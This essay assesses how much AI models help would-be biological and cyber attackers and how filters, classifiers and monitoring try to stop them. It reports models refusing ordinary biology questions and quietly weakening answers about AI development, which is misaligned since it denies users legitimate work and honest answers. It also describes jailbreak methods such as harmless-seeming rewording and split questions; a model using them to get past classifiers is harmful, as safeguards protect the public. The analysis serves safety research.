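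## How much do answers help someone who means harm?

Governments keep most of their tests of weapons knowledge secret. Researchers have published much more about biology, where tests can use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The cheapest way to start measuring uplift, or how much a model helps someone who means harm, is to give the model an exam and compare its score with those of experts.

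The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio published in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

The scoring explains much of why experts do so badly in their own subject. Each question lists several statements, and an answer earns a mark only if it selects every true one and no false ones. With five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), while someone who judges each one correctly 90% of the time does so about 59% of the time. The models are well ahead of the experts, but the raw scores exaggerate the gap.

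An exam can't measure how much a model would help a person, because a beginner may ask the wrong question or follow a wrong answer without noticing. Researchers test this with randomised trials. They give everyone the same task and access to the web, and let a randomly chosen group use a model as well.

Researchers usually report uplift as a ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. The ratio alone can mislead because it doesn't show how many more people succeed. Raising the success rate from 1% to 4% gives a ratio of 4 but adds only three successes per hundred people, while raising it from 50% to 70% gives a ratio of 1.4 and adds twenty.

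OpenAI and the research organisation RAND ran early comparisons of this kind in 2024, using written tasks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), neither found that the models gave a significant advantage over the internet alone. Those models are long out of date, so the studies are now mainly of historical interest.

### Biology on a screen

More recent models greatly help people with biology problems that can be solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models from the first half of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with models beat experts without them.

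However, the novices had plenty of time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The ratio also started from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the overall scores at 5% without models and 17% with them. On those figures, the post is right that the novices' absolute competence remained low.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. People must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good advice. This suggests that uplift could grow as people get better at using the models, even if the models don't improve. The models' safeguards did not seem to matter much, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

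### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. Its 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked in a real laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the web, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off.

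The participants had five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff told them what to achieve, but the participants had to find a method themselves and pick out the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help.

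Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that models hinder people.

The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more people completed the step with models than without for 21 of them.

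Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the interval allows

Suppose that 20 in 100 novices can complete some laboratory task with only the web. The best estimate is that 28 could complete it with a model, with an interval of 15 to 52. So the models of mid-2025 may have mildly hindered novices or more than doubled the number who succeed. In the analysis, the chance that the models helped at all is 85.5%.

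For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw counts give 0.79. The estimate is higher because it also uses evidence from the other tasks, where the group with models did better. This is reasonable with only nine successes in all, but the estimate then depends on the assumption that models help to a similar degree with different kinds of work.

The trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. They had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In their separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

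The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak, and it does not show that there was no uplift. The trial is evidence against very large effects, however. The top of its interval, 2.62, is just below 2.63, the bottom of the interval that Zhang and colleagues found for work on a screen. The two studies define success differently, so the gap of 0.01 means little, but together they suggest that models helped more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

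It is hard to say whether a real attacker would do better or worse than these students. He would have to equip a laboratory, obtain every material and combine the separate tasks into one project without attracting attention, whereas the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to combine the tasks. But he could work at night, recruit a friend and continue after the eighth week. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. He notes that 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to them, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the most useful thing to send.

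Uplift in the laboratory would not raise the danger to the public proportionally, because laboratory work is only one stage of an attack. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimate is only a rough guide because such outbreaks are very rare, but a doubling would still be serious.

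### Trials with newer models

All of these results concern models that companies have since replaced several times, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with the models of 2026. Such trials are slow and expensive, which explains the delay. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which companies launched four new frontier models. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR's author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the cheaper exams predict anything. He thinks a few months of uncertainty may be tolerable for a closed model, because its owner can tighten the safeguards later. This does not work for a release that nobody can withdraw, such as an open-weight model.

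### The case that information is not the bottleneck

Many specialists expected models to help less in the laboratory than on exams. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study biological weapons programmes, had argued for years that a lack of information is not what holds these programmes back. Scientists in past programmes had documents, money and state support, but still struggled to reproduce work that had succeeded elsewhere. Much of what they lacked was tacit knowledge, which is hard to convey in documents.

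Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that organisation matters too. Specialists in different fields have to cooperate for a long time, and the secrecy that protects a weapons programme also prevents them from talking freely. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack in the 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. The cult did kill people with a nerve agent, so its failure with biological weapons is only limited reassurance.

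Individuals face a similar difficulty. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times, says making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. According to the same article, someone also has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and fix the problem in the next one, a skill people can't learn from a textbook alone. Participants in the trial seem to have run into this difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. People with models also considered them less useful in the eighth week than in the second.

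### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

A later study of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them. This step is done on a computer, and a model should be good at it.

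In the group with models, the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41%. Of the 60 people who asked for materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, according to their notebooks, and four more used the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have produced the right DNA, and 12 of them did. The original analysis counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, which made it look as if nearly four in five of them had failed for lack of bench skill. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right.

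If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed bad advice may also have been more skilled at the manual work. Still, the models' mistakes probably caused much of the failure. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

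Models can stop making mistakes much faster than people can acquire skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial might therefore find that models help more, although correct advice about DNA would not have helped the participants who failed at something else.

### How hard is laboratory skill to acquire?

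In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one, that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

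The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants managed it with only the web. But the same people did very badly on the whole core sequence. An attacker working in secret also probably lacks the teachers that students in ordinary courses have. The claim about the simplest route is hard for outsiders to check, because good evidence for it would describe the route.

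SecureBio published this essay and the study of the notebooks, and it built the Virology Capabilities Test. Its staff know the subject well, but much of the case against the tacit barrier comes from this one organisation.

The main disagreement is about troubleshooting. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew their lessons from a time when readers could not ask a written document questions. A person whose experiment has failed can now describe the result to a model, upload a picture, get a diagnosis and try again. If past programmes failed for lack of an experienced colleague who could spot the mistake, a good enough model might do part of that colleague's job. It would help much less if the cause was poor manual skill, missing materials or quarrels between departments.

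Current models do well on written questions of this sort. Every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) beat the expert reference on an exam about laboratory work with human pathogens, similar to the virology one, scoring 48.3% to 61%. But in an exam question, an expert has already noticed what matters and described it in the right terms. A novice who doesn't know that a detail is important will leave it out, and the model will diagnose a different problem.

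Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, leading models matched or beat experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA, so the experimenters did not need manual skill for that step. They did need the robot, and joining DNA is only one of many steps, but the need for such skill may turn out to be a weaker barrier than it was for the Soviet Union.

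### When the answer is the weapon

Most of these obstacles disappear with computer attacks. Attack code needs no laboratory or delicate materials, and it runs as well for a beginner as for an expert. It is also quick to test. A novice who gets a wrong answer about growing cells may not find out for a week, but code that doesn't work usually fails at once, and the novice can include the error message in the next question.

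Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, and AISI reports that it also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

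A success rate of 3 in 10 may be good enough for an attacker whose attempts take only computing time, though it would be poor for a biologist whose every attempt takes a month. If the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success.

On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert somebody. AISI's simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* summed up AISI's first results, published in April 2026, as showing that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-protected networks. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's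 GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early version of Mythos Preview. That may be a reason to think Anthropic's model less special, but it also means two companies had built a model that could succeed on this test.

These tests measure what the model can do when somebody points it at a network and gives it tools. They do not measure uplift the way the biology trials do, because they have no comparison group working without the model. A model that could only answer questions would need a person or a short program to run each command, but the person would not have to understand the command.

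OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The claim about many well-protected systems goes well beyond what AISI found for Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI restricted who could use these abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

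The designation rests on OpenAI's own testing, which is a reason for some suspicion, since companies like to advertise powerful products. But the finding also obliged OpenAI to add safeguards and limit what it could sell, so it was not obviously convenient for the company.

### What Anthropic concludes about biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, the judgement is harder because developers can't let a model build the weapon and see whether it works. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with creating new ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report released with the model in July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

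The conclusion about CB-2 has become less certain as models have improved. Anthropic decided that its more capable Claude Mythos 5 was also below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model below CB-2 can still be of serious help to a capable group.

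How much an answer helps depends partly on how help is defined. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026, from helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support to being able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, which it may be if the company always meant the stricter test. But a model that helps a competent team without replacing its best scientist seems closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

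Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1, observed that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on tests that people have to run. Such tests are probably more realistic than automated ones, but other researchers can't easily repeat them. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May 2026, with an earlier model. MCNAIR could assess only what Anthropic had published. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided whether its own model had passed.

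CB-2 is about experts, while almost all of the published trials recruited novices. The people who gain most from an answer may be between the two, in what Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone". In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, and Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists. They would have needed little help growing cells. To measure what a model adds for such people, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts and define success at something nobody has done before. A METR author expects those trials to be substantially harder to run than the trial with students.

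## Can filters on questions and answers stop it?

A company can try to keep the most dangerous answers from an attacker even if it doesn't know how much its model would help him. The large developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to decline some requests or answer them only in general terms, and they add classifiers that check the questions and answers and can stop an exchange. Anthropic's newest models also pass some blocked requests to a weaker model. Each layer checks a question, an answer or a whole conversation, and can miss a danger outside what it checks.

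### Refusal learned in training

Developers have traditionally taught refusal by rewarding a model for turning down harmful requests and answering the rest. The model learns to sort requests into two groups. This works well for openly malicious requests, but a dual-use request belongs in both groups.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) demonstrated the problem with o3, one of the company's earlier models, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked it twice for the same details of an electrical circuit for setting off fireworks. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more like a plan. The information was the same, so at least one of those decisions was wrong. A company can make its model consistent by having it refuse every question about, say, virology, but then the model fails students and doctors.

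Refusal training also does little against people trying to get around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a test on a sample of prompts from testers who had tried to extract forbidden information from a Claude model. A version without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and the version with it did so for about 14%. The testers had often reworded their questions to look harmless, which probably explains why both figures are low. The rewording also left few signs of harm that could trigger a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards safer alternatives, notes that safety based on refusals can remain "shallow and brittle".

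### Answers that stay general

Yuan and colleagues proposed judging the answer instead of the question, an approach they call safe completions. A model trained this way can reply to a dual-use request but should leave out the details that would make the reply dangerous. For example, OpenAI's policy lets a model give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions someone could follow.

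The training has two stages. In the first, the model sees each request together with the written safety policy and learns to choose between a full answer, a general one, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. In the second, it practises on more requests, and other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Multiplying the scores for helpfulness and safety means that a completely unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Suppose someone asks about car theft. A complete working method might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview with advice on protecting a car might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. If the scores were added instead, the working method would get 1 and the refusal 1.1, so the training would hardly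 distinguish between them.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. Yuan and colleagues therefore also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts overall. On 620 biology prompts, however, the two were equally safe, though the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. GPT-5's safety gain in biology may therefore come largely from its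 greater ability. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the method better, which would also fit the results.

Another model gave most of these scores by applying OpenAI's own policy, but people who had not seen the policy broadly agreed. They rated 90% of the smaller model's answers safe with the new training and 87% with the old. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30%.

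The gain in helpfulness therefore seems well supported, and it matters to the many people whose questions used to be refused outright. It is less clear how much the method does to stop a capable attacker. For someone with enough training, a general answer can still be what Bostrom called an idea hazard. The wording of the question also still matters, because the policy tells the model to refuse anyone who states a harmful purpose, even if the information is otherwise allowed, so an attacker can get the overview by not mentioning his purpose.

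### From written rules to a blocked answer

Both kinds of training rely on the model to police itself. Classifiers are separate models, so they can block an exchange even when the main model has agreed to help. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US government is one example. Sharma and colleagues developed a more general method, which works as follows:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. One for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying certain chemicals.
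2. A model without safety training invents questions for every category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and add artificial attempts to get round the safeguards.
4. Two classifiers learn from the examples. One reads the user's question and the other reads the answer.
5. As the main model writes, the second classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of one) whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

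The list of permitted content is as important as the list of restricted content, because without it the classifiers would block too many harmless questions. The written rules also make the system easy to change, because when the company identifies a new danger, it can rewrite the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting for real attacks.

The system has to stop a flagged answer mid-sentence because users see the text as the model writes it, and the company can't take it back. During testing, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which for a while made one tester's method look far more successful than it was.

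Anthropic tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None submitted a method that got the model to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. On a sample of their prompts, the classifier for questions cut the share of harmful answers from about 14% to 2%, and adding the classifier for answers cut it to 0.5%.

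But that version was useless as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder one, aimed at chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own training. It raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. People usually quote these figures, but human testers spent their thousands of hours on the earlier version. The 0.38-point increase also comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

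### Reading the question and the answer together

A classifier that reads only the answer can miss its meaning. "Yes, the second one" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each part of the answer in the context of the conversation. This worked better but took 50% more computing power.

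To save money, the system first checks each exchange with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, and the probe calculates a weighted sum of these to estimate whether the exchange is becoming harmful. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already produced the numbers. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so an oversensitive probe is acceptable.

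Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. In the table, a serious bypass is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Ordinary requests refused | Added computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious bypasses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
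| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, a large saving if the last generation still added about 24%. The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their table lists 0.073% for the last generation, so refusals fell by about a third on a like-for-like basis.

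There is even less evidence on bypasses. The last figure in the table represents a single serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, we would expect 3.7 serious bypasses in that many attempts, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. The new system is probably stronger, but the difference could be partly luck, or reflect which testers took part.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

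In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system usually passes it to an older model instead of refusing it.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged requests about biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message. Developers who build on the models have to set up the switching themselves.

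Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, works in much the same way. It passes requests about dual-use biology to Opus 5 and some hacking requests to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. It blocks some other requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which could help a competitor copy the model.

The main advantage is that a mistake does less harm to an honest user. A student whose question about cells triggers the classifier still gets an answer, probably a good one. This lets the company make the classifier more sensitive than it could if every false positive ended in a refusal.

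The handover limits an attacker to the help the weaker model can provide, so it protects the public only if that model is safe enough. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, so much of the protection against those weapons has to come from Opus 5's own safeguards. The limit also rises over time. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out, but by August they were going to a more capable model.

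Anthropic at first treated requests for help developing advanced AI models differently. Fable 5 could weaken its answers to these requests without telling users, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. Anthropic's help page now lists this subject among those where users see a notice.

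The one advantage of weakening answers secretly is that an attacker can't easily tell when the safeguard has been triggered. If the system shows a notice, he can reword his request until the notice stops appearing. But if users know that a system may secretly give worse answers, they can't fully trust any of them, and an engineer or doctor who relies on a weakened answer could do harm without knowing it.

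### Who gets blocked by mistake

A filter that refuses only 0.05% of exchanges can still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches it. The filter refuses 50 exchanges in every 100,000, so the other 49 are harmless.

The average also doesn't show which users are refused most often. If professional biologists sent one message in a thousand and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filter refused half of their messages. Nobody has published refusal rates by type of user, but complaints suggest that they are very uneven.

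Fable 5 blocked far more than 0.05%. In *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a press report from the launch, Anthropic said that over 95% of sessions involved no handover to Opus, so up to almost 5% may have. A session can contain many requests, so this rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05%. Users posted screenshots of the model refusing to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and to answer a question about mitochondria, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*. An anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

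Anthropic replied to such complaints in August with *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It had launched the model with almost all biology blocked because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic had since rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and said that this cut the number of biology questions handed over to Opus 5 by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still handed over, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

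*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes a test by a biology researcher and a colleague, Joshua Quick. They asked several models how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells, for a method of finding microbes in patients' samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and the leading open-weight models answered. Quick, an expert on the subject, scored two of the open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

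This evidence comes from one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. The researcher reached the models through an outside service, which may be why the request didn't pass automatically to Opus 5. Still, several other models gave the information, so Opus 5.5's refusal didn't keep it from anyone. The refusal only sent an honest user to a competitor, and it would have done the same with an attacker.

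Security work has the same difficulty. Anthropic warns on its help page that people who use Fable 5 for cybersecurity "should expect high fallback rates". Opus 5.5 will scan source code for flaws but may hand over requests for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems.

Public pressure can lead a company to adopt filters that flag more harmless requests. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had got it to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, and admitted that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A company would rather make that mistake than allow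 a jailbreak, because a false positive annoys one programmer, while this jailbreak had taken the product off the market for more than two weeks.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still hasn't reached anything dangerous. It calls this a "safety margin". The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

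OpenAI seems to have struck a different balance. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that OpenAI's executives were reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on them. Claude's restrictions, by contrast, reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were responding to a hantavirus outbreak.

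### When no single exchange is harmful

Refusal training, safe completions and any classifier that checks one answer at a time would not stop the museum thief who asked about humidity control and road access, because no question he asked or answer he received was dangerous by itself.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation has a better chance of stopping misuse. It could detect that a person who claims to be planning an art class keeps asking about the security of one warehouse. But the person can start a new conversation for each question, and the classifier then treats them as unrelated.

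The operator can supply some of the missing context by having filters check more text. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, search results and what the system remembers about the user. But this means that something the user didn't type can trigger a block. Cremieux's anonymous biologist feared that a history of interest in biology could be enough to have every question refused. A biologist's history looks like that of someone who wants to misuse biology, because both have asked about the same things for months. Following a person across many conversations takes monitoring, which is a different safeguard from filtering.

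### What developers claim for their filters

Both Anthropic and Cunningham et al. acknowledge that determined testers have got past such filters. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It claims that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks take a lot of effort, and says that it and its partners aim to find serious jailbreaks before attackers do.

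Some evidence supports the claim that filters make attacks take more effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the one serious bypass of the newest system took 30 hours to find. Getting round a filter can also make the answers worse. Two methods that worked on the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would give about 25%. An attacker who can't recognise a wrong answer would gain little from the second method, but the gap between the two suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

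Sharma and colleagues also argue that a filter that lets some answers through can still stop a long project. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker needs a detailed answer for each of ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, he gets all ten about 0.6% of the time. This assumes the chances are independent and he has no other source. If textbooks cover eight of the ten steps, he needs only two answers from the model, and his chance rises to 36%.

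A jailbreak also has to be found only once. If the person who finds it publishes it, others can use it until the company blocks it. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that takes this into account. It would score how far a method takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. The first criterion is close to uplift, and by that measure the Amazon researchers' finding was minor.

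To find jailbreaks early, Anthropic invites outside researchers to report them and plans to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. But an attacker who discovers a jailbreak has every reason not to report it, so the company would have to notice him in its own records. Anthropic also charges for some refused requests, including those its biology classifiers block before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. This makes repeated probing more expensive, though biologists whose innocent questions are blocked also pay.

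### What the EU's Code asks for

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models and gives examples of suitable safeguards. According to the law firm BCLP, these include filtering training data, changing a model's behaviour, releasing it in stages and giving tools to others who deploy it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds making the model's reasoning visible. Refusal training and safe completions both change a model's behaviour. The chapter also lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, which covers classifiers. It has no separate entry for handing requests to a weaker model, which resembles staged release in keeping the strongest abilities from most users.

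The Code also addresses the biologists' complaint. Its introduction, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It acknowledges that these methods take more technical effort than less precise ones. Anthropic took about two months after Fable 5's launch to let the model answer most everyday biology questions, and professional biologists were still waiting.

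## Does it help to know who is asking and what else they have asked?

Even if the museum thief asks each question in a new conversation, the company that runs the assistant has records of them all and can connect them. It may also know who he is. So a company can look for misuse in what a person asks over weeks or months, and it can check people's identities and give more help to those it trusts.

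### Judging a person's history

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used a language model at each stage of recruitment to apply for jobs fraudulently. There is nothing wrong with asking for a cover letter or for practice answers to interview questions. The fraud shows only when somebody compares the requests and sees, for example, that one account has asked for letters in a dozen names. The paper also gives the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports it cites, he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

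To test whether a monitor could find such people, they needed questions that a safe model would refuse. They couldn't use a leading set of questions about dangerous knowledge, because two Claude models of the time answered more than 99.9% of them. Instead, they had a model write 4,800 variants that were more harmful, and kept only those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and capable models with looser safeguards agreed on. This left fifty biology questions and some on computer security.

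They then split these questions into innocent-looking parts, did the same with questions that models answer freely, and tested whether a classifier could tell the two kinds of parts apart. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on such parts.

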